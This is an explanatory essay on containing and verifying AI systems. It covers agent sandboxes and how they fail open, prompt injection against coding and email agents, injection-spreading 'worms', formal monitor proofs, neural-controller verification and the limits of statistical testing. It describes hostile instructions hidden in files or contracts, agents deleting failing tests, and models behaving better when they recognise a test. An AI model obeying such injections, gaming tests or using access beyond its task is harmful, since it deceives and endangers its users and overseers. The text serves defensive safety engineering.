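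A sandbox claim should also lapse when people connect something more valuable to the inside of the sandbox, because access matters as well as skill. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do grows with capabilities and access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access was routine by the time it wrote the article. If failures became ten times rarer while the worst damage grew thirtyfold, the expected harm would triple.

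Annual sandbox reviews would be too slow to keep up with new models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that capabilities had advanced faster than several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A company that changes the model behind its coding agent whenever a better one appears has to repeat the escape tests each time, or rely on a boundary strong enough not to need them.

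### Why reach is not permission

Even a perfect sandbox boundary does not prevent unwanted actions inside it. The coding agent is allowed to write to every file in the disposable copy, including the test that the program fails, so it could make the failure disappear by deleting the test.

In 2026, agents at several organisations affected real systems in ways their operators had not intended. Some got past a boundary, some reached the systems because someone had misconfigured a boundary, and some used access that people had deliberately given them. A stronger boundary helps in the first case and correct configuration helps in the second. Neither helps in the third, where the operators had failed to restrict what the agents did with their access.

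Security engineers call one version of this the confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority for the wrong person or purpose. For example, a coding agent might read an instruction hidden in a downloaded file and carry it out with permissions it received for the user's task. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, list the confused deputy among the threats to agents that run on a user's own computer. Their software puts a gate in front of the agent's tools that takes account of permission settings and, where necessary, the user's consent. They say the system has no formal guarantee of safety.

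Asking the user for approval also has a limit, because people who have to approve one action after another stop reading what they approve. Odersky and colleagues make this point and add that lists of permitted commands miss dangerous sequences, such as reading a secret file and then sending a message.

### Programs that cannot leak

Odersky and colleagues handle such sequences in TACIT, their system of compiler-checked Scala programs, by attaching the restriction to the data. They assume that a cloud-hosted model may be cooperating fully with an attacker and that any text it reads may contain hostile instructions.

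Suppose an agent has to compare confidential contracts and summarise what has changed:

1. The contracts arrive in a sealed wrapper. The agent's program can hold the wrapper but has no permission to open it.
2. The program passes the wrapper a function to apply to the text, such as one that finds the differences between two versions. The compiler accepts only a pure function, which computes a result and has no other effect, so it cannot write a file or contact a server.
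3. The result comes back sealed as well. A second language model, with no tools and no memory of earlier requests, turns the differences into a summary.
4. The program writes the summary to the one output file that it may use, and a person with the right clearance can read it.

The agent organises the whole job without reading the contracts. The compiler rejects any program from the agent that would send their text anywhere, no matter how many permitted steps come between reading the text and sending it.

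The experiments tested whether language models can write programs that satisfy the compiler, and whether the compiler then blocks particular kinds of unsafe behaviour. The paper reports that the compiler reliably prevented leaks and malicious side effects, with the small drop in task performance already mentioned. The small drop is the more informative finding, because nobody could have proved in advance that language models would cope with such a strict compiler. The type system is meant to block leaks, so good results there mostly confirm that the software works as designed.

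TACIT does well on the first two of Anderson's requirements. One library is the only route from the agent's programs to files, networks and other programs, and the compiler bans the language features that could evade its checks. TACIT does less well on the third, because its users must trust the Scala compiler, which is far larger than seL4, and the feature that tracks permissions is still experimental. Programmers can also exempt parts of the library from the checks if they take responsibility for proving them safe. The compiler can't check whether the service running the second language model is set up to retain nothing from earlier requests. It would be sensible to run TACIT inside an ordinary sandbox, not in place of one.

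It also only partly solves the problem of authorisation. If a contract contained the sentence "report that nothing has changed", the second model might follow it and write a false summary. TACIT would stop that sentence from causing the agent to send the contracts to a stranger, but writing a false summary to the right file breaks no access rule. Deleting the test breaks no access rule either, unless someone has made the tests read-only.

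### When the sandbox isn't running

All this evidence concerns a sandbox that is switched on, but GitLab, a company whose platform runs coding agents on customers' projects, documents a case where it may not be. Its sandbox checks every network request against a list of approved domains and lets the agent write only to its working folder and a temporary one. The sandbox can start only if the package of software the job uses includes the sandbox program, the job runs on one of GitLab's runners (the machines or processes that execute such jobs), and the job has permission to create isolated areas for users and files. If any of these conditions fails, the job runs without the sandbox and leaves a warning in its log. Nobody may have a reason to check the log, because the agent may still finish its task.

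A mechanism that fails open allows everything when it stops working, while one that fails closed blocks everything. The lock on a fire exit should fail open, because people must be able to leave during a power cut. A sandbox should fail closed if its absence would expose passwords and source code, since a refused job causes only some delay and a human programmer can take over.

A small share of unprotected jobs can outweigh everything else. Suppose the sandbox contains 999 of every 1,000 harmful commands when it runs, but one job in 100 runs without it. The share of harmful commands that get through is

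$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.011$$

This share, 1.1%, is about eleven times what it would be with the sandbox always on. Making the sandbox ten times better would reduce the share only to 1.0%.

Version 19.6 of GitLab added a setting that makes such jobs fail instead. An administrator can apply it to a whole group of projects, and individual projects cannot override it. The setting works by detecting the sandbox program inside the job, but a project that supplies its own package of software also chooses which program has that name. GitLab says it cannot guarantee complete isolation in those cases.

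Projects can also list commands that prepare the job, for example by installing software. These commands run before the sandbox starts and have access to the login tokens of whoever launched the job. GitLab warns that anyone who can edit the list can influence what runs in a colleague's environment, so it recommends that a security reviewer approve every change. A reviewer who examined only the sandbox's network rules would miss this risk.

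The configuration is therefore part of the evidence, but reading it isn't enough. GitLab advises running a test job that prints what it could and could not reach. A similar check can run at the start of every session, before the model receives its task. The supervising software tries to contact a forbidden address, write outside the working folder and read a protected file, and the session doesn't start if any attempt succeeds. The software should also try something the rules permit, because a computer with a broken network connection would also fail to reach the forbidden address and so appear well protected. The model shouldn't run these checks itself, since the sandbox exists in case the model is unreliable. The software should repeat the checks during long sessions, because settings can change after the start.

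Keeping the results is as important as getting them. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a hypothetical evaluator who discovers after three months that a test environment was misconfigured, and who might not be able to tell a particular customer whether their tests used the faulty version. The commentary proposes recording the version, the configuration, who approved it and what changed for each evaluation. For the coding agent, each session could store its configuration with the results of the start-up checks, somewhere the agent cannot edit. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend this kind of storage for transcripts of agents' actions.

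### Is sandboxing enough?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he discusses agents in separate sandboxes that had left each other instructions through a shared service, changing what the recipients did. Green sees in this the two halves of a computer worm: a message that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the message on. Personal AI assistants that read and send email would provide the same conditions outside a laboratory. OpenAI's researchers had released evidence that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves, although Green noted at the end of September that nobody had yet seen such an attack in the wild.

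Whether a worm spreads depends on two numbers. If a hijacked agent sends the message to $n$ other agents, and each obeys with probability $p$, it hijacks on average

$$R = n\,p$$

more. Above 1, the number of hijacked agents grows; below 1, the outbreak dies out. With 40 recipients and a 5% chance of obeying, $R$ is 2. Each assistant could be in a flawless sandbox without changing this, because sending email is part of its job and the sandbox has to allow it. Limiting each assistant to ten automatic messages would bring $R$ down to 0.5, and so would training that cut the chance of obeying to 1.25%.

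The argument is strong for assistants whose work is communication, but weaker for the coding agent, which has no need to contact other agents. If its designers give each session its own package cache and use the read-only server suggested earlier, $n$ is zero for those two routes. The agent's edits remain a route if other agents later read the merged project, so the human reviewer should check them for text addressed to an agent as well as for faulty code.

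AISI also changed more than the sandbox boundary after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given agents internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. Before resuming evaluations, AISI tightened control of that access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work, with more security improvements to come. The monitoring and the reassessment address what agents do with access they legitimately have, which a stricter network rule could address only by removing the access.

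OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in November, saying that what happened in July showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It now uses different layers of protection as a model moves from training into use, and requires a safety review before each move. A report on the announcement by the Chinese technology site ITHome describes what employees can let a model access once it enters internal use.

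| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxed systems; no live internet during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal use | Wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever users and organisations connect to it | Alignment and system-level controls, increasingly |

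Alignment here means training a model to act as its developers intend. Relying on isolation first and alignment later is reasonable, because a model that must work with real systems can't stay cut off from them. But the safety argument then depends less on the sandbox, which engineers can attack and measure, and more on alignment, which is much harder to test. Much of the evidence for alignment also comes from inside the sandbox, where a model that recognises a test may behave better than it will later. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track this and set levels at which they stop. A company that can't rule it out can still keep whatever isolation the job permits. For example, an agent that repairs software tests needs access to the code, but not to Slack or most of the internet.

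## Can the policy and its surroundings be verified as one loop?

Unlike Simplex, whose guarantee leaves the policy out of the proof, closed-loop verification includes it. Engineers combine models of the machine, its actuators and the neural network in one calculation, compute every state that the loop can reach, and check that none is unsafe. If the check succeeds, the proof covers the network's decisions, so the machine needs far fewer interventions to stay safe.

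### Computing every reachable state

Suppose a small network keeps the warehouse vehicle in the middle of an aisle, and the vehicle hits a shelf if it drifts more than 60 centimetres to either side. The network reads the offset $y$ from a magnetic strip in the floor and commands a sideways correction $u$ at each step, so

$$y_{k+1} = y_k + u_k$$

The vehicle may start anywhere within 20 centimetres of the middle. A verification tool first bounds the corrections the network can make over this whole range. Suppose it proves that the correction always points towards the middle and is within 2 centimetres of half the offset. After one step, the vehicle is at most 0.5 × 20 + 2 = 12 centimetres from the middle.

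A cruder tool might record only that the correction lies between −12 and 12 centimetres. It would then have to include the case of a vehicle that is 20 centimetres to the right and moves another 12 to the right, even though this network never makes that correction.

| Step | Largest offset, linking correction to offset | Largest offset, treating them separately |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 cm | 20 cm |
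| 1 | 12 cm | 32 cm |
| 2 | 8 cm | 50 cm |
| 3 | 6 cm | 77 cm |

Both columns include every state the vehicle can reach, but the right-hand one also includes many it can't. A tool that overestimates like this can be trusted when it reports that the loop is safe. When it fails to prove safety, as the cruder tool does at step 3, the vehicle may still be safe. Each step's overestimate also feeds into the next, which is why long time horizons are difficult.

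The left-hand column proves safety beyond three steps, because every start within 20 centimetres leads to an offset within 12. That is inside the original range, so the same argument applies at every later step. The calculation can include an actuator as a range of possible outputs. If a worn steering motor delivers between 80% and 100% of each correction, the limit after one step rises from 12 to about 14 centimetres and the proof still holds.

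Bounding the network's output takes the most computation. A common type of artificial neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on when it is positive. If the input could have either sign, there are two cases to check, and 50 such neurons give about $10^{15}$ combinations. Tools therefore use simple bounds that cover many cases at once, and split the input range into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose.

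### What current tools can handle

Developers of these tools compare them in an annual friendly competition, most recently described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark controllers are typically networks with a few layers and tens or hundreds of neurons, and the properties checked usually cover seconds of operation.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) tested a new tool, CLIPPER, on the competition's 2025 problems, which comprise 12 tasks on nine systems. The largest include an aeroplane described by 12 variables, such as position and speed, and an attitude-control problem with six. CLIPPER solved both, while the established tool CORA solved neither. A third tool, immrax, also solved both but took four to six times as long as CLIPPER. CORA was faster on some of the other problems. These comparisons let the system change only at fixed time steps, so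 they reveal little about what happens between steps.

Twelve variables are enough for some useful controllers, but a proof of this kind covers only one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat it whenever they retrain the network.

### Why a camera breaks the method

Boeing's experimental taxiing system steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels (216,000 input values) and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

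Camera input is hard to specify as well as large. To compute what the network might do two metres left of the centreline, a tool needs the set of all images the camera could produce there. Nobody can write down that set, because the images vary with the sun, rain, tyre marks and dirt on the lens. Engineers can substitute a program that generates images, but the proof then covers only the images the program can generate.

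### Working backwards to what the network must do

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids modelling the camera by splitting the proof in two. In its simplest form, described for systems with neural networks in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), engineers first show that everything except the network satisfies the safety property $P$ as long as the network satisfies an assumption $A$. They then show separately that the network satisfies $A$:

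$$\frac{M_{\text{rest}} \models A \rightarrow P \qquad M_{\text{network}} \models A}{M_{\text{rest}} \parallel M_{\text{network}} \models P}$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies", and $\parallel$ means that the two parts run together.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues compute the weakest assumption about the network, which permits all and only the sequences of outputs that keep the system safe. This demands less than assuming that the network's estimates are always accurate. Software derives the assumption from the rest of the system without analysing the network, so it doesn't have to be recomputed when the network is retrained.

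*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates such an assumption with a simplified taxiing model. The model divides the taxiway into five lanes and allows three headings: left, straight and right. At each step the controller steers left, straight or right. The aircraft fails if it leaves the taxiway, which means going more than 8 metres from the centreline, or if its heading is more than 35 degrees off the centreline.

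Working backwards from those failures gives rules for each situation. In the leftmost lane and pointing left, only a right turn is safe. It is harmless there if the network wrongly reports "on the centreline, pointing left", because the controller turns right for that report too.

For an aircraft that starts straight on the centreline, the same rules limit which sequences of outputs the network may produce. "Left, left" turns the aircraft too far, and "left, straight, straight" takes it off the taxiway, but "left, straight, right" is safe. A monitor can enforce these limits during operation by tracking the network's outputs and stopping the aircraft before they complete a forbidden sequence.

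This only works while the aircraft's position can be inferred from the steering commands, as it can in the model. A real aircraft slips and drifts in the wind, so a position estimate based on commands alone would gradually become less accurate, and the monitor needs its own way to measure position.

### Replacing the camera with a table of errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues' closed-loop analysis estimates how often the taxiing system would fail with its actual network. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it reported each lane and heading. In the analysis, the resulting table replaces both the camera and the network. For example, when the aircraft pointed right, TaxiNet reported "right" for 51.6% of images, "straight" for 37.7% and "left" for 10.7%. PRISM, the model checker from the delivery-vehicle trial, combined these probabilities with the controller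 and the aircraft model. The computation doesn't grow with the size of the network, so PRISM could analyse the system with a 24-layer network over a horizon of 30 in under a tenth of a second.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that checks the network's internal activity for patterns that had accompanied large errors on other images. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and accuracy on those was 76% instead of 70% for heading and 66% instead of 62% for lane.

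Their results for the whole loop appear as graphs, but the published probabilities are enough to calculate the first few moves from a straight start on the centreline:

| Within three moves | No guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns too far | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard more than halves both risks. Without it, the fourth move alone adds about 2.4 percentage points to the combined risk, which would be far too high for a real aircraft. Much of this may come from the coarse model, in which two turns in the same direction take an aircraft from straight ahead to past the limit. The comparison between the columns is therefore more informative than the percentages.

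The analysis also treats every image as an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Under that assumption, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about three in 100 million. But if a low sun spoils one image, it will probably spoil the next nine, and the system will abort much more often. Errors can persist in the same way, and two similar errors in a row can turn the aircraft too far.

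*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this problem. TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, so a table that pools both can give an imprecise answer, as the average miss rate did for the warehouse camera. The paper uses a separate table for each condition, but somebody still has to list the conditions.

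The error rates are also uncertain because they were counted from a limited number of images. TaxiNet never placed an aircraft from the leftmost lane on the right of the centreline, but this was tested on only 398 images, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to account for this, but the calculation covered only three moves within two hours, and even that required leaving out errors that never occurred in the data. In the one case where they could check, including those errors made little difference.

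### Monitoring the aircraft on the runway

Collins Aerospace instead added independent position monitors to a network for taxiing aircraft. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. One integrates GPS velocity, another integrates acceleration, and the third finds the painted line with conventional image processing. A selector uses the estimate with the least uncertainty. If the aircraft is too far from the line, or would be by the time it stopped, a contingency manager orders it to slow down or halt.

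Slowing down is a useful intermediate step. It shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft blocks the runway less often.

The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the code is correct, and used assume-guarantee contracts to check that the components fit together. They then tested the design with deliberately badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases. Cofer reports these as individual runs, without failure rates, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how often it does. The proofs also assume that the position estimates are correct. GPS can be wrong, position estimates calculated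 from acceleration accumulate errors, and glare could affect the image-processing monitor as well as the network.

NASA researchers used a simulator to find where two aircraft-taxiing networks fail, then turned the findings into monitoring rules. He and Schumann (2024) analysed the networks, which the system's designers supplied, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*. Each simulated run takes about three minutes, too long to try every combination of conditions, so they used a statistical model to predict the outcomes of untried runs and select new ones close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

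The researchers had trained neither network, but could trace one weakness to training data that all came from 9 a.m. Performance was satisfactory in the morning and best around noon, but dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. The resulting rule allows operation only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m., which seems generous because performance dropped after 2 p.m.

The first network was better overall but failed when dirt on the lens covered certain parts of the image, while the second was worse overall but less sensitive to the dirt's position. The monitor therefore switches to the second network when it detects dirt in one of those parts, and to a conventional fallback if neither network is suitable. Another rule forbids the aircraft to stay right of the centreline and keep pointing right for more than ten seconds. In an example from He and Schumann's 2023 conference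 version, the monitor likewise waits for ten seconds of blurred images before changing networks. Such delays prevent false alarms, but the aircraft keeps moving while the monitor waits.

The two networks also made different errors when He and Schumann tested them alone. Both still steered satisfactorily in normal conditions because the controller tolerated those errors, so accuracy on images would have been a poor guide to how the loop behaved.

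| Study | How it deals with the network | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | Replaces it with measured error rates | That the images represent operation and that errors are independent from one image to the next |
| Cofer | Surrounds it with monitors and proves the switching logic | That the monitors' position estimates are good enough |
| He and Schumann | Searches a simulator for unsafe regions and writes rules to avoid them | That the simulator is realistic and the search found every unsafe region |

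The approaches would work better together. The simulator search could suggest separate conditions for the error tables, and Cofer's monitors could supply the position that a weakest-assumption monitor needs.

### How confident should the vehicle be in its own proof?

A proof about the loop is useful only while its assumptions are true, and some of them concern things a vehicle can't observe directly. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline using sonar. The researchers could verify the network that steers the vehicle, but the one that interprets the sonar was too complex, so they assumed that its readings were accurate to within a fixed error.

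They then listed the proof's assumptions and worked out when each matters. The accuracy of the measured distance matters when the vehicle has detected an obstacle, and the possibility of a missed obstacle matters when it has detected none. Their explanation says this correctly, but their printed formula reverses part of it. The formula requires "no false alarms" when there is no detection and "no missed obstacles" when there is one, so a monitor built from it would have checked the wrong assumption.

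The experiment in Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues' *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) used a simpler version without obstacles. The vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds, during which the steering network makes 15 decisions. One monitor estimated the probability that the vehicle's position and heading were among those for which verification had succeeded. The other estimated the probability that it was responding to commands as the model predicted. The proof needs both assumptions, so the simplest combined confidence is the product:

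$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

This is exact if the assumptions hold or fail independently. If one cause, such as a strong current, tends to break both, their failures overlap and the true probability is higher, up to 0.9. If they fail at different times, it can be as low as 0.8. Common causes are more dangerous when the vehicle needs only one of two sensors, because assuming independence would give 0.99 when the true figure could be 0.9.

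In 194 simulated runs, a fin sometimes jammed and limited how sharply the vehicle could turn. When either assumption failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so the assumptions were well chosen. Each monitor's score is how often it would give a randomly chosen safe moment more confidence than an unsafe one, where guessing scores 50%. The monitors scored 80% and 66% alone, and the product of their confidences scored 82%. A method that learned from joint data on both monitors and the assumptions scored 92%.

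The product was therefore only slightly better than the stronger monitor. In its worst confidence band, it also overstated the chance of safety by 18 percentage points on average. Tuning the monitors to be cautious removed this overconfidence, but the typical error grew from 11 to 31 points, so a vehicle that acted on the result would often stop unnecessarily. The monitors also aren't fully separate, because the one that estimates position relies on the same model of the vehicle's motion that the other is checking.

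Ruchkin and colleagues prove that if the combined monitor never overstates the chance that the assumptions hold, it never overstates the chance of safety. This follows because verification has shown that the assumptions are sufficient for safety. However, their bounds for the product cover only two monitors, and the "real" vehicle in the experiment was a detailed simulation.

### Proofs about a language-model agent and its monitor

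Reachability analysis is impractical for a language model, much as it is for a policy that uses a camera, because the network is enormous and nobody can describe all the text it might read. But a proof can assume almost nothing about the model's behavior and rely on the monitor, as Simplex does. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives definitions and proofs of this kind, verified by the proof-checking program Isabelle, for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

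Dongol describes the monitor by its current state, a rule for allowing or denying each tool call, and a rule for updating the state afterwards. For example, the state might list the tools the agent may still use. A trusted planner fixes the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. The language model carries out steps of the plan but may also obey the attacker.

Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection lets the attacker distinguish two values of the user's data only when the reference agent would also let the attacker distinguish them. Requiring that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's data would be too strict, because an assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free.

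The main result, the fence theorem, concerns a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. With this monitor, every plan is secure in Dongol's sense. Before the first read, the model has seen no hostile instructions. Afterwards, the monitor denies any calls those instructions request, and the attacker doesn't see denied calls.

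Dongol proves or disproves security for 25 small example agents, including these:

| What the monitor does | Result |
|---|---|
| Lets an agent open web pages after reading an email | An injection can send out the user's account number in a web address |
| Withdraws web access when the agent reads the email | Secure |
| Withdraws the sending tool only after the agent has read an email and then a secret | An injection can send the secret first |
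| Lets the user approve the next message, whatever it contains | An injection can use the approval to send private data |
| Lets the user approve the exact text of a message | Secure if the attacker sees only the messages and their order, but timing can leak information |

The last row shows why the definition has to specify what the attacker can observe. If the private data matches the approved reply, the injected message passes the monitor and arrives one step early.

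The theorem doesn't need a description of how the language model works, but it assumes limits on the model's behavior. Each injection may trigger only a single call, and the schedule for when the model obeys injections must be fixed in advance. The proof doesn't cover a model that changes tactics when the monitor refuses a call, and the earlier experiments with gates suggest that such changes matter. The theorem also covers only leaks, so an injection that deletes files without sending anything to the attacker doesn't count as a violation.

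The proof excludes the coding agent in the running example for a more basic reason. The agent chooses each command after reading the output of the last one, so it has no fixed plan and there is no reference agent to compare it with. If it only has to run the tests and summarise a downloaded package's documentation, designers could have it plan those steps first and remove its network access before it opens the package. If it has to find an unknown fault, it can't plan that far ahead, but its sandbox can still apply the fence from the start by never providing a tool that sends data out.

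As with black-box Simplex, a monitor that blocks everything would pass, so Dongol says developers must check separately whether the agent can finish its task. Fencing the sending tool, for example, would stop an assistant from answering the email it has just read.

### What the research agenda leaves open

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, published in October 2026, proposes extending the assume-guarantee approach to machines that use large general-purpose models. The models would turn sensor data into an explicit description of the surroundings, and conventional software would reason about that description. The models would not control the machine directly.

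A contract at this boundary would specify the data format and the information that must accompany each output. When a perception model reports a pedestrian, for example, it should also report where and for how long the observation is valid, how uncertain it is, what evidence supports it, and in which conditions the model is reliable. It should be able to output "unknown" so that the planner doesn't treat a guess as a fact. A language model may draft the contract, but other tools and people have to check it.

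The agenda identifies four unsolved problems. Somebody has to write the specifications, and the underwater vehicle's formula shows how easily they can contain mistakes. The simplified description has to be faithful to the world, and five lanes and three headings represent it only crudely. Researchers have to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a proof about a controller and an error rate from a set of images. Finally, certification has to keep up with changes to the model, its data and its operating domain. If Boeing retrains a taxiing network, for example, the error table has to be updated, though the weakest assumption for the network can stay the same.

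## How much can testing the whole system show?

A proof about the loop covers only the assumptions somebody thought to include. Driving the complete vehicle on its real floor tests all the assumptions together, including any that nobody wrote down. But accidents should be rare, and showing that they are rare enough takes a great many trials.

If the vehicle has a collision on a fraction $p$ of its trips, independently from one trip to the next, the probability of $n$ trips without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean trips, engineers can reject any value of $p$ that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

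$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes a number of test trips without a collision, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its collision rate is at most about 3 divided by that number. After 3,000 such trips, the limit is one collision per 1,000 trips. The same rule works for hours or miles. One collision during the test raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3.

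### A billion hours and 275 million miles

For failures that could destroy an airliner, designers commonly aim for fewer than one per 10⁹ flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates, even for software designed to tolerate faults. Extrapolating from a falling failure rate did not make this possible either. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

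*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, studied the same problem for road deaths. It used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the report's result as 275 million miles without a failure, which is 3 divided by that rate. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

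Even a car that is safer than a human driver could easily fail this test. One exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over the distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of causing none and passing. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance of passing, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Some of Kalra and Paddock's estimates of the distance needed run to hundreds of billions of miles, and they concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

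The rule also assumes that the system stays the same throughout, that the test conditions match those of later use, and that the trials are independent. Three thousand trips down an empty aisle don't support a claim about a busy one. If the vehicle makes ten trips an hour and the lighting changes once an hour, 3,000 trips provide only 300 separate samples of the lighting. If lighting causes the collisions, the supported limit could be one collision per 100 trips instead of one per 1,000.

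### What a new version can inherit

Monthly retraining violates the first assumption. A fleet of 1,000 warehouse vehicles, each driving 5,000 hours a year, accumulates five million hours annually. If there were no accidents, those hours would support an upper limit of 6 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. But if the count restarts with each new network, each version accumulates at most about 417,000 hours, and the limit is twelve times higher.

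Bayesian methods can reduce the amount of testing needed by combining test results with what engineers already believe about the system. If those beliefs are optimistic, however, the conclusion may depend more on them than on the tests. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses a variant called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state their beliefs only partially, and the analysis assumes the least favourable possibility consistent with what they stated.

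In a simple version, engineers have confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal $\epsilon$, and they want to show that it is no higher than a looser limit $p_r$. The least favourable assumption is that the system only just meets its goal if it meets it at all, and otherwise lies just above the limit. After $n$ trials without a failure, their confidence in the limit is at least

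$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p_r)^n}$$

Testers who start with 80% confidence that a system meets a goal of one failure in 10,000 trials need about 1,730 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that it meets a limit of one in 1,000. Without that initial confidence, they need 3,000. Starting with 50% confidence doesn't reduce the testing, because they then need about 3,270 trials. For road deaths, starting with 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers cuts the required test distance from 275 million miles to 69 million.

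*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to a car that gets new software or moves to another city. If engineers are certain that the car is at least as safe after the change, those 69 million miles count in full and it needs no more. If they are only 99% certain, it needs about 19 million more.

A doubt of 1% therefore greatly increases the testing needed, and even 99% certainty about a retrained network seems hard to justify. In Terrosi and colleagues' study, the car was less safe with a later controller than with an earlier one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes reusing data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component as probably infeasible, on the grounds that nobody can explain how the versions differ. That is the right default, but it seems too strict if engineers have independent evidence for the comparison,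 such as the condition-by-condition check described earlier.

Evidence can also lose most of its value when only the system's surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a vehicle moves to an operating domain with fewer difficult scenarios, and engineers are 90% confident that the change does not make it less safe. In this example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old domain replace only about 120 in the new one. Once the vehicle has completed 200 scenarios in the new domain, the old evidence raises confidence from 84% to 90%, and more of it would add little.

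Companies can also release a system gradually, using the results of each stage to justify the next. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calls this "confidence bootstrapping" and cites both work arguing that it is inevitable and a method for limiting the risk. The 3/n rule gives a rough upper bound on that risk. After a million hours without an accident, the rule puts the rate at no more than three accidents per million hours, so another 100,000 hours should bring at most 0.3 accidents on average. Moving straight to ten million hours could bring 30.

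### What was switched on during the test?

Engineers can test the policy by itself by turning the monitor off, though they usually have to do this in simulation or with soft obstacles. Only trials of the whole system, with the monitor on, support a claim about accidents in the warehouse, and only if the monitor, its threshold and the brake are the ones that customers will get.

Each intervention by the monitor provides information before anyone gets hurt. In the glare example, there are about seven justified interventions and three accidents in 100,000 hours with the original network. A sudden rise in interventions after an update is a good reason to withdraw the update.

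A fall in interventions is harder to interpret. With the retrained network that created more hazards in glare, interventions would drop from 7 to about 3.3 per 100,000 hours while accidents rose from 3 to 4.2. A manager who looked only at the intervention log would conclude that the update had helped. A second sensor that records close approaches without intervening would help expose the mistake.

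Zhao and colleagues also studied human interventions, using data from 51 months of road tests by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. Waymo kept updating the software during the tests, and the researchers fitted statistical models to the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over. These counts depend on the drivers as well as the software, because a nervous driver takes over more often.

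### Simulating the rare cases

A simulator can run millions of trips without endangering anyone, but most of them will be uneventful. If a person steps out in front of the warehouse vehicle on one crossing in 10,000, and the vehicle hits the person in 2% of those cases, the collision rate is two per million crossings. In 100,000 randomly simulated crossings, a person will step out about ten times, and there will probably be no collision.

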